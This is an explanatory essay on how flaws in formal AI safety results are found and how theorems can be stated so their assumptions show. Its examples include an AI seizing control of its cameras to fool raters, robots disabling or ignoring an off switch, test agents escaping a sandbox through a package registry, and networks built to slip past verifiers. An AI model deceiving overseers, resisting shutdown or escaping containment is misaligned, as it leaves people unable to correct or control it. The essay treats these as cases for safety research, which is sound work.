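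## Who checks formal claims and what their checking finds

Many of the well-known problems in formal AI safety work came to light when one or two researchers produced a small example. The table gives the year of each claim and the year of the challenge that most changed how people read it.

| Claim | Made | Challenged | By whom | Where | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prediction converges on every random sequence | 1997 | 2004 | Hutter and Muchnik | Conference paper | Explicit counterexample |
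| AIXI is Pareto optimal | 2002 | 2015 | Hutter himself, with Leike | Conference paper | Proof that every policy is |
| Utility indifference (2015 formula) | 2015 | 2015 | Soares and colleagues themselves | Same paper | Toy examples |
| Off-switch game | 2016 | 2017 | Carey | Paper | Relaxed assumption (correct programming) |
| Safe interruptibility | 2016 | 2017 | El Mhamdi and colleagues | Conference paper | Relaxed assumption (a single learner) |
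| Superintelligence cannot be contained | 2016 | 2021 | CSER | Website | Toy example |
| Attainable utility preservation | 2018 | 2020 | Armstrong | Forum | Toy example |
| Unambitious AGI | 2019 | 2019 | Christiano and Dai | Forum, partly for prize money | Re-reading the assumptions |
| Coherence arguments | By 2019 | 2023 | Thornley | Forum | Re-reading the cited theorems |
| Power-seeking theorems | 2019 | 2024 | Thorstad | Paper | Re-reading, later a toy example |
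| Harms's power formula | 2024 | 2025 | Harms | Forum | Toy problem |

Six of the eleven challenges came within about two years, but the table makes delays look shorter than they are because it omits flaws that haven't been found yet. Harms's 2024 formula is included only because its flaw was found quickly. If another formula from that year has a flaw that takes 13 years to find, as the emptiness of AIXI's Pareto optimality did, it still looks sound today. The table also uses publication dates, which can be later than the date a problem was first raised. A critic had put the subagent problem to Turner before Armstrong published a worked example.

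The original authors took part in three of the challenges. Most of the other challengers already worked on related problems, so the table is weak evidence of what complete outsiders would find. It also can't show how often peer review catches false theorems, because those rejections usually leave no public record.

### Two committees, one paper

In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. Some claims became more careful on the way to publication. Turner and colleagues turned their claim about resources into a conjecture, and Alfonseca and colleagues changed "such containment" to "total containment". Reviewers may have prompted these changes, or the authors may have made them on their own. But the workshop version of Nayebi's paper kept a condition that leaves its many-round guarantee almost empty.

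The best measurements of reviewer agreement come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of the papers and rejected more than half of those the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 23% and estimates that repeating the review would replace about half of the accepted papers.

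Neither experiment measured whether reviewers find errors. Committees also judge novelty and importance, and two committees could agree perfectly while both overlooked an omitted condition. The results suggest that acceptance at such a conference is only weak evidence that a safety theorem is better than one that was narrowly rejected.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes in things like formulas, derivations and tables. It flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263 (83%). Most of the mistakes were minor.

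At that rate, a 2025 paper would contain about five real mistakes that the model could detect, plus any it missed. The rise since 2021 is harder to interpret because papers with more material have more places for mistakes. The method also counts only errors in the text, so it would count none in the proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which is correct.

### Paying for objections

Anyone can comment on a forum post, and comments have caught errors. Taylor got Armstrong to withdraw a claim about causal counterfactuals, and a reader's counterexample led Thornley to narrow his rule for agents with incomplete preferences. But nobody is assigned to check the algebra in a post, and Harms's formula was open to comments for 17 months before Harms found the flaw.

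One way to attract critics is to pay them. In *Prize for probable problems*, Paul Christiano offered $10,000 in 2018 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. In this approach, called iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI, and a new AI then learns to imitate the whole team. Christiano most wanted critics to raise a problem, try the natural repairs and show that those failed too, because an objection that defeats only the current version doesn't show whether a revised version would work.

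The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to a security measure. Christiano meant to protect the team by showing each member only a little information, too little to manipulate that member. Langlois argued that many such members passing notes can together carry out any computation, so some input could make the team do what an attacker wanted even if no single member was corrupted. A third critic received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint clearly. Christiano said the contest helped clarify his thinking and showed him where to write more clearly.

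This contest, like Cohen's later one about his unambitious agent, depended on an author who wanted to hear about flaws and could recognise a good objection. An author who rejected every objection would learn nothing from running the same contest.

### Alternating between an algorithm and its failure

Christiano also does this kind of criticism on his own. *My research methodology* describes how he alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it leads to an AI that deceives people and resists correction. A single story is enough to reject the algorithm, however unlikely it is. His account goes through three rounds:

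1. An AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and shows people a pleasing fiction.
2. AI assistants now help the raters by pointing out consequences they missed. But the AI's model of the world may be too complicated to break into pieces that assistants can examine. Nobody can then find out what the model predicts will happen out of the cameras' view.
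3. The AI must now use a model of the world that people can understand. Suppose the model that predicts the videos best describes only atoms. Adding facts about people and cameras would make it longer without improving its predictions, so the search for a good model leaves them out.

Christiano then found that the third story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate every detail of a world that includes the computer. This didn't rule out a milder version in which the AI's concepts are merely strange to people, so he went back to improving the algorithm.

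This method is fast because one extreme toy case is enough to show a failure, and thinking of one is often easier than predicting how an algorithm will behave in practice. Its conclusions also depend less on what future AI turns out to be like. But finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story may be impossible, and Christiano put the chance of success at 25–50%. The method also never ends in a proof, and Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a failure, followed by much practical work.

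What checkers find also depends heavily on which failure stories count as plausible. One critic said that nobody can fully control what an AI learns, and that this worry would serve as a failure story for any algorithm. Christiano answered that a story has to describe how something bad happens. This requirement is useful because an objection needs specific steps before anyone can show that it is inconsistent, as happened with his own.

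The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, turned the method into a contest about *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows when people can't check. Under the rules in the center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning proposal had to survive every counterexample already published. This gave entrants a clear target, but a new counterexample could still defeat a winning proposal. The center received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

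### Paying for solutions

Most prize money in the field has gone to new ideas. The AI Alignment Prize received 40 entries in its first round and 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to LessWrong, the forum associated with it. A lack of prestige and the time needed to organise the contest were two bottlenecks. In the last round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded one of two top prizes of $7,500 to Turner's attainable utility preservation (*Announcement*). Armstrong's counterexample, a robot with a spare set of parts, came later. The judges may still have chosen well, since a flawed proposal can be the best entry, but the prize does not show that the method works.

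*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for work on two problems, including the shutdown problem. The contest drew 118 submissions. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports seven main prizes totaling $61,000. The largest, $16,000, went to Thornley for an early version of his shutdown theorems and his proposal to give up completeness. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for the impossibility proof about sane pure bets and weak indifference.

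Nate Soares, first author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, commented on both entries for the judges. He praised Thornley for breaking the problem into separate assumptions and asking which of them designers could weaken. He expected Snyder's result to be useful for analysing other proposals. His comments are about whether the theorems help other researchers, not whether each step of the proofs follows.

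Less than nine hours after Akash (2023) posted the results on a second forum, in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, Carey commented that corrigibility isn't quite what a safety guarantee needs and recommended a different property, "shutdown instructability". This criticism concerns what the theorems should be about, so nobody could have reached it by checking the winning proofs.

### Rewriting another researcher's theory

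*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) restated a whole research programme, whereas a contest examines one proposal at a time. John Wentworth had spent several years developing the idea that different minds, human or artificial, tend to summarise the world in the same way. If so, an AI would have many concepts that people recognise, which would make it easier to tell the AI what they want. But Wentworth had spread the theory over many posts and stated most of the mathematics informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem.

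Chan, Lang and Jenner separated two claims that people often treated as one: that many minds learn similar abstractions, and that these abstractions consist of redundant information, which one can recover from many different parts of a system. For example, one can tell how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it, but can learn almost nothing about distant atoms from the motion of a single atom. They divided the two claims into smaller ones and asked which of these the theorems supported.

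They also wrote out full proofs of two of Wentworth's results. The simpler one is the *telephone theorem*, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → … be a chain in which each variable depends on the past only through the one before it. What Mₙ reveals about M₁ is the probability distribution P(M₁ | Mₙ). According to the theorem, this distribution settles down along the chain:

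P(M₁ | Mₙ) − P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) → 0 as n grows.

Information about the first message can only decrease along the chain and can't fall below zero, so the loss at each step must shrink towards zero.

The rewriting confirmed the theorem but showed that two popular readings of it are wrong. One appears in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the review's appendix, which quotes Wentworth as saying that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". The theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If each player passes on a perfect copy of a million-page file, the summary is the whole file.

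The second reading, that information survives only if some quantity is exactly equal from one link to the next, is false. If each player copies down a number with a small error, and the typical error halves at every link, no two neighbours have exactly the same number, but most of the information survives for ever. Wentworth's original post had a section on this, but a later summary left it out, so it is an omitted condition in the strict sense.

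Chan, Lang and Jenner also proved a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, with some technical conditions still to settle. Roughly, if a short summary captures all the information that a large, sparsely connected system contains about some unknown quantities, then most of the system follows a mathematically convenient kind of distribution. Wentworth had hoped to show that natural abstractions provide such summaries, and had mentioned a proof in 2022. When the reviewers asked about it, he said that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the statement had an 80% chance of being false too.

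Some of the gaps they found would remain even if every proof were complete:

- *Form.* The theorems measure how much information two minds share, but not whether either could use the other's version. A well-encrypted message contains the same information as the original for anyone with unlimited computing power, and is useless to everybody else without the key.
- *Choice of variables.* Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions then share information, because one reveals the side the other is on. Describe the same particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and the shared information can disappear.
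- *Infinite distance.* The telephone theorem describes the far end of an endless chain. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, and most useful concepts are like the gear's speed.

No theorem established that different minds learn the same abstractions, which was the claim that mattered most for safety.

Wentworth accepted much of this criticism. He agreed with the points about form and infinite distance, said he was already working on both, and admitted that he had been overexcited when he called one claim "basically proven". He defended his choice of variables by arguing that physical influences are local, which favours some descriptions over others. One reviewer doubted this because physicists often describe many particles by their common centre of mass.

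They also disagreed about precision. Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that one counterexample can refute a precise claim, while a critic of a vague claim has to refute every version of it. Wentworth replied that researchers who don't yet know the right definitions shouldn't make the wrong ones rigorous, and that academics often add formality to make work easier to defend rather than to find the truth. Both points seem right, but a theorist who chooses informality depends on someone else to check the work. Wentworth had written that he hoped a mathematician would clean up the details. It took about a year and a half for Chan, Lang and Jenner to do this for the two theorems they proved.

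One of the three later judged that the criticisms still held but that the review had been less useful than hoped, partly because interest in natural abstractions had declined. Such reviews need several skilled people and the original author's cooperation, and they may appear after most readers have lost interest.

### A theorem that waited half a century

Wentworth had himself repaired a much older result. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that anything that controls a system both well and simply must be a model of that system. The claim appeals to AI theorists because it suggests that a capable agent must contain a model of the world. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, but criticizes it for making misleading claims and never clearly stating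 what it proves. According to a comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper's notation and worked out his own guess at the theorem.

A heating controller illustrates what the theorem establishes. The controller detects whether the weather is cold, mild or hot and sets the boiler to keep the room temperature as steady as possible. If it is optimal and has no needless complexity, it always responds to the same weather in the same way. Its setting is then a function of the weather, which Conant and Ashby count as a model. By this definition, a card listing a boiler setting for each of the three kinds of weather is a model of the weather. The proof is simple, but the definition doesn't match what "model" usually means.

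*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) changes the problem so that the controller needs something much closer to what people mean by a model. The controller now sees only indirect evidence, such as a thermometer reading, and must store information in memory before it learns its task, which might be to save fuel, protect the pipes or keep plants alive. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the memory must preserve everything the reading reveals about the weather, because discarding any of it would make the controller worse at some of them.

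The repaired theorem requires a sufficient variety of tasks, a condition absent from the 1970 title. A controller with one fixed job may need no model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, by other researchers, drops the assumption that the system's state and the controller's response completely determine the outcome.

### What AI reviewers catch

Language models could do some of this work. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah in which models looked for a single planted error in each of 13 computer science papers and found 7 of them.

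Litvak (2026) ran a larger test in November 2026, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and reported it in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, because different systems caught different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

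That pattern suggests that hidden assumptions may be hard to find, since they are also missing from the page. They may be even harder to find than the sentences Litvak deleted, which had once been in the paper, because a theorist may never have thought of the missing condition. But psychology papers contain few theorems, so the comparison is only suggestive. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, and a system that flags every sentence would catch many errors but be of little use.

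Checking a proof is also different from judging a proposal. Careful checkers should end up agreeing on whether a step in a proof follows, but whether a definition captures corrigibility, or an assumption will hold for real machines, is a matter of judgement. Only two of the eleven cases in the table, the 1997 convergence proof and Harms's argument about which policy the formula rewards, depended mainly on faulty reasoning. A perfect proof checker would have missed most of the problems in the other nine.

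## How to state a result so that its assumptions can be seen

Critics exposed many of these flaws with a small example or a close reading of the conditions. Theorists can do much of this checking themselves while writing up a result, and can word it so that later readers know what to check. The methods catch different kinds of failure, and some take far less effort than others.

### A sentence about the off switch, rewritten

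People often summarise the off-switch result by saying that a robot unsure what people want will let them switch it off. More precisely, under the six conditions below, proposing an action and letting the person decide has a higher expected value for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. The examples reuse the earlier numbers, where asking is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 2.

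| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| 1. The robot values the action exactly as the person does. | A robot with a sign error in its reward function expects to gain by ignoring the person. |
| 2. The person knows what the action is worth and allows it only if that is more than 0, and the robot knows this. | If the person answers wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot acts without asking. |
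| 3. Nothing depends on what the robot could do later. | A robot with 99 rounds left stays on after an order to shut down. |
| 4. Asking is free. | If asking costs more than 4, the robot acts without asking. |
| 5. The person's answer is the robot's only further evidence. | A robot that can read the person's diary does just as well with its switch disabled. |
| 6. The robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad. | A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking. |

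A second robot with the same goal doesn't need its own row, because condition 2 already excludes the human errors that make that robot a problem.

A numbered list of conditions helps catch omissions, because an engineer can check whether a particular machine meets each one. The examples show that each condition is needed. If removing a condition changes nothing, the theorem doesn't depend on it, as Christiano noticed with the memory machinery of Cohen's unambitious agent. However, a list can include only the conditions somebody has thought of.

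The interpretation belongs in a separate sentence, so that a reader can reject it and still accept the theorem. Here it could be: "Uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch." The further claim that a particular trained system has that reason needs evidence that the system meets the theorem's conditions.

An abstract has room for at least the conditions most likely to fail. For example, it could say, "A robot that shares a person's goal, but is unsure what that goal is, does best to let the person decide, provided the person never errs and asking has no downside." Titles can also help prevent misreading. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* encouraged misleading headlines. The title "No Program Can Recognise Every Harmful Program" would have described the same proof and been much harder to misread.

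### Every policy in a tiny world

Harms's formula for a person's power looked sound until Harms worked through a toy problem, which can be small enough to check completely. Suppose there are two sets of values, and the AI can serve the first set, serve the second, or cause ruin. A policy assigns one of these outcomes to each of the four combinations of real and expressed values, so there are 3⁴ = 81 policies. With the earlier payoffs (1, 0 and −100), the obedient policy scores 0.5. Twenty-four other policies score higher, and each causes ruin in at least one case where a person acts on their real values.

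The same search can test other definitions. Let S be the formal score and π* the behaviour the designer has in mind. Among all policies π with

S(π) ≥ S(π*),

the designer looks for the one that people would like least. If it is terrible, the definition doesn't match the concept. This search would have shown quickly that an agent which does nothing counts as Pareto optimal in Hutter's sense.

The result depends on what the toy world contains. If ruin isn't a possible outcome, there are only 16 policies, the obedient one scores highest, and Harms's formula looks fine. The early tests of attainable utility preservation had this limitation because their gridworlds contained no parts for building a second robot. A good test world therefore includes what designers fear, such as a way to build another machine or influence the person at the button.

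### Structured proofs

A toy case tests the conclusion without showing which step of the argument is wrong. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) recommends a format that makes faulty steps easier to see. The writer replaces prose with numbered steps and gives each one a short proof that names the facts it uses. If a step isn't obvious, the writer breaks its proof into smaller numbered steps. The last step must be the statement to be proved.

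Lamport, a computer scientist, tries this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The claim is that if a function's slope is positive everywhere on an interval, the function increases on that interval. Spivak begins by choosing two points in the interval, a and b, with a < b. By the mean value theorem, the slope at some point x between them equals the average slope:

f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).

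The slope is positive and so is b − a, so f(b) > f(a).

If every step must be proved, the first step fails, because an interval can consist of a single point, which leaves no two points to choose. The proof also ends with a statement about a and b, without concluding that the function is increasing. A new first step fixes both problems: by the definition of "increasing", it is enough to assume that a and b are points in the interval with a < b, and to prove that f(b) > f(a).

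Lamport then imagines a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. The child's questions reveal that the mean value theorem applies only to continuous functions, a condition Spivak's proof doesn't mention. The gap is harmless, since a function that has a slope everywhere is continuous, but the author can't know that without noticing the gap.

The reasoning behind Harms's formula was also a short piece of prose. In Lamport's format, it would look roughly like this:

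1. Serving the expressed values does well on the first average.
2. In the second average, the AI can't aim for an outcome that is bad by v in particular, because it has no information about v.
3. Therefore, the highest-scoring policy serves the expressed values.

Step 3 doesn't follow. Ruin is bad by every set of values, so the AI can lower the second average without knowing anything about v. An author who had to justify step 3 would probably have noticed this, but only if they were honest about what was obvious. In *Making Math More Rigorous* (2022), Lamport advises authors to keep justifying steps until everything seems obvious and then go one level deeper.

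### The NeurIPS checklist

Conferences can require some of these habits. NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its checklist, and the first three items of the 2026 version apply to theorems:

1. *Claims.* The abstract and introduction should accurately reflect the paper's scope and include important assumptions.
2. *Limitations.* Authors should point out strong assumptions, say how well the results hold up when these fail, and consider how they might fail in practice.
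3. *Theory assumptions and proofs.* Every result needs its full set of assumptions and a complete, correct proof. The statement of each theorem should give its assumptions or refer to them.

Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a sentence or two of justification. The questions are the right ones, but nobody has to check the answers thoroughly. Authors may put proofs in an appendix, which the same instructions describe as "optional reading" for reviewers. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, correctness is the main criterion for theory papers, but reviewers need not verify every line. Reviewers should also judge assumptions partly by the norms of the existing literature, so an assumption that a whole field takes for granted, as much of AI safety did with complete preferences, is likely to pass.

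There is little evidence that checklists improve papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) studied the checklist that NeurIPS used in 2019, which was mainly about experiments. Only 34% of reviewers said the answers were useful for evaluating a paper. Papers with more "yes" answers often had higher acceptance rates, but that could have other causes, and Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the work had improved. They also didn't know how accurate the answers were. As a rough indication, about 40% of authors said they had provided code, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers.

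Reviewers in computational linguistics were more positive about a similar checklist. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), 17.0% found it very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. Reporting may have improved after the checklist was introduced, but neither study measured whether readers better understood a theorem's conditions.

An AI assistant can compare an author's checklist answers with the paper. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered one to NeurIPS authors, who used it on 234 papers. A later survey received only 78 responses, and more than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful. Of the 52 who gave written feedback on problems, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could get better scores by making up justifications.

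### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks a proof more strictly than any checklist. The author writes the definitions, conditions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses Lean to prove that Q-learning converges, partly because published convergence proofs have been unreliable. One peer-reviewed paper contained a major result that its authors later reported was entirely wrong, and the first edition of a well-known textbook had a major gap. *CertRL* (2020) had already given machine-checked proofs for value iteration and policy iteration, two methods that calculate a best policy from a known model of the world. Q-learning is harder to analyse because it learns from random experience.

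Zhang's theorem has these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent follows one fixed policy while it learns.
- Under that policy, it can get from any combination of state and action to any other, and its returns don't follow a fixed cycle.
- At step t, it moves its estimate by a fraction 1/(t + 2)^ν of the gap to the target, where ν is between 2/3 and 1.

The agent's estimates then converge to the true values with probability 1. The strange range for ν comes from Zhang's method of proof and isn't a fact about Q-learning. The fixed policy is a more important restriction. An agent that acts on what it has learned changes its policy over time, and Zhang leaves that case to future work. So the theorem doesn't cover the interruptible agents of Orseau and Armstrong, whose behaviour is supposed to approach the best policy as they learn.

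Even the name "Q-learning" can mislead, because two correct theorems that "Q-learning converges" can be about different algorithms. Some older proofs concern a version that counts its visits to each state-action pair and uses those counts to set the size of its updates. Zhang points out that practitioners rarely use that version.

Lean doesn't check whether a name matches its definition. Its mathematics library has a condition called *IsMarkovKernel*, which requires only that a rule for moving between states give probabilities that sum to 1. It doesn't require the Markov property, which is that the next state depends only on the current one. A reader who relied on the name would think a theorem assumed the Markov property when it didn't.

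The inequality at the core of the off-switch theorem would be easy to write in Lean, but it has no term for the human. The assumption that the human is rational comes in when someone uses max(U, 0) as the value the robot gets by asking. A formal model could describe the human's choice explicitly, but a person would still have to judge whether real people choose that way.

Machine-checked proofs have become practical much sooner than some experts expected. In 2022 Lamport thought they would remain impractical for most mathematics for a couple of decades. Three years later Zhang, who started with no knowledge of Lean, completed the Q-learning project in three months of part-time work with help from Gemini and ChatGPT. Zhang found that the models were better at proving formal statements than at translating theorems into formal language. Models have improved a great deal since, but people who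 rely on a theorem still need to know what it means, whoever translates it.

### Verified networks and computer arithmetic

Even a rounding error can stop a theorem from applying to a machine. Some verifiers try to prove that a neural network will give the same label to every slightly altered version of an image. Many of them assume that the network computes with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but a computer rounds its results.

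Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just confirm that no permitted change would alter the label. They then searched for permitted changes that altered it anyway because of rounding. Using 32 images of each kind and five ways of running the network, they found counterexamples in 16 of 160 cases for digits and 66 of 160 for photographs.

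Jia and Rinard chose borderline images on purpose, so we can infer little from these numbers about how often verified networks fail in ordinary use. The failures they found do refute the verifier's guarantee that there are none. They recommend, among other things, that a verifier's developers state explicitly what kind of computer arithmetic their guarantee requires.

Many later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that they still aim to bound the network's output in exact arithmetic. A deployed network's output may differ, and can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. For example, in a standard format that stores 53 binary digits, with results rounded down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1.

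Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. None of the verifiers they tested caught this. In mid-2025 they knew of no verifier with a valid guarantee for computers that vary the order of operations unpredictably, as parallel processors often do. Fixed-point arithmetic may avoid this problem because it limits the rounding error.

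### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make proofs like these the basis for controlling very capable AI. Their proposals, known as "guaranteed safe AI", have three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof is mathematical, so nearly all the assumptions about reality are in the world model and the specification.

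Supporters see this as a strength because a proof covers every situation the model allows, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried. Engineers can also inspect and correct a written model, which is much harder to do with what a neural network has learned. The model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a range of possibilities, and the AI can switch to a cautious fallback when events don't match the predictions.

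Critics reply that this leaves the hardest work undone. An AI that gives advice or runs a business affects the world through what people do in response, and nobody can model those responses well enough to prove much about them. Nobody has a complete definition of harm either. A model that allows for every possibility might rule out every useful action, but a narrower model might leave out an important one.

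The escape of OpenAI's test agents through a package registry supports both sides. A proof based on the faulty model would have been useless, but with an accurate description of the registry, engineers would have been unable to prove the environment secure, which could have led them to the hole. The approach therefore seems most promising for systems that engineers can describe fully, such as a small sandbox or a piece of control software. It is much less convincing for an AI that acts mainly by influencing people.

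### Corrections that readers can find

Some mistakes will get through whatever authors do, so it matters how they correct them. Lamport used to tell audiences that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain false theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised and explained that the figure covered papers with either a false theorem or a faulty proof. It came from George Bergman, an algebraist who read papers carefully before reviewing them. Of his 84 reviews, 28 reported errors, but only 11 (13%) reported incorrect results. Lamport added that the reviews covered only one area of mathematics and that what counted as an error was partly subjective.

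This is a model correction because it identifies the error and gives the evidence, along with its weaknesses. But corrections don't always reach people who saw the original claim. Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* reports the original claim that a third of papers contained a false theorem.

Harms also kept the mistaken power formula as a warning and explained what was wrong with it, which makes the mistake easy to find. The narrower wording in Alfonseca and colleagues' 2021 abstract is much easier to miss, because a reader has to compare two abstracts to notice it. A short note in each new version saying which claims or conditions changed, and why, would help anyone who relied on the old one.

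### What these practices cost

Careful statements take time and space. Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's proof is about 40% longer, and a referee called the style of one of Lamport's longer proofs "very tedious". One mathematician used this method to look for a known error in a textbook proof, and after hours of searching found it only while typing up the result for Lamport. In Zhang's project, a single equation that people would accept at a glance took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the total. NeurIPS allows nine pages for the main text, so a table of conditions and examples leaves less room for the results.

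Readers may also dismiss a model because it comes with a long list of conditions. The off-switch game is unrealistic in several ways, but it shows clearly why a machine might have an incentive to keep its off switch working. Its simplicity also made it easy for critics to vary the assumptions. If reviewers rejected every model with unrealistic assumptions, authors would have a reason to hide those assumptions. NeurIPS says it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which is a good rule if they follow it.

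Formalising an idea too early can also commit researchers to the wrong definitions, as Wentworth argued about natural abstractions. It makes sense to begin with quick checks such as a toy case, which may take an afternoon and which a theorist can try before the definitions are final. A machine-checked proof is easier to justify once the definitions have settled and other people have started to rely on the result.

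### Practices and cases

The table compares five practices across eleven cases. "Found" means somebody exposed the flaw in roughly this way. "Likely" is a judgement that the practice would have exposed the flaw or made it plain to readers, and a dash means it probably would not have. The table omits version histories because they help only after somebody has found a flaw.

| Case | Drop each condition in turn | Put conditions in the title and abstract | Work through a tiny case | Look for bad behaviour that scores well | Structure or machine-check the proof |
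|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on every random sequence | – | – | – | – | Likely |
| AIXI's Pareto optimality | – | – | Likely | Found | – |
| Utility indifference | – | – | Found | Likely | – |
| Off-switch game | Found | Likely | – | – | – |
| Safe interruptibility | Found | Likely | – | – | – |
| Superintelligence cannot be contained | Likely | Likely | Found | – | – |
| Attainable utility preservation | – | – | Found | Likely | – |
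| Unambitious AGI | Found | Likely | – | – | – |
| Coherence arguments | Found | Likely | – | – | – |
| Power-seeking theorems | – | Likely | Found | – | – |
| Harms's power formula | – | – | Found | Likely | Likely |

Tiny cases exposed five of the eleven flaws, but that count partly reflects which flaws are easy to find. The "Likely" entry for attainable utility preservation is one of the least certain, because the search would have found the flaw only if somebody had thought to include spare robot parts in the test world.
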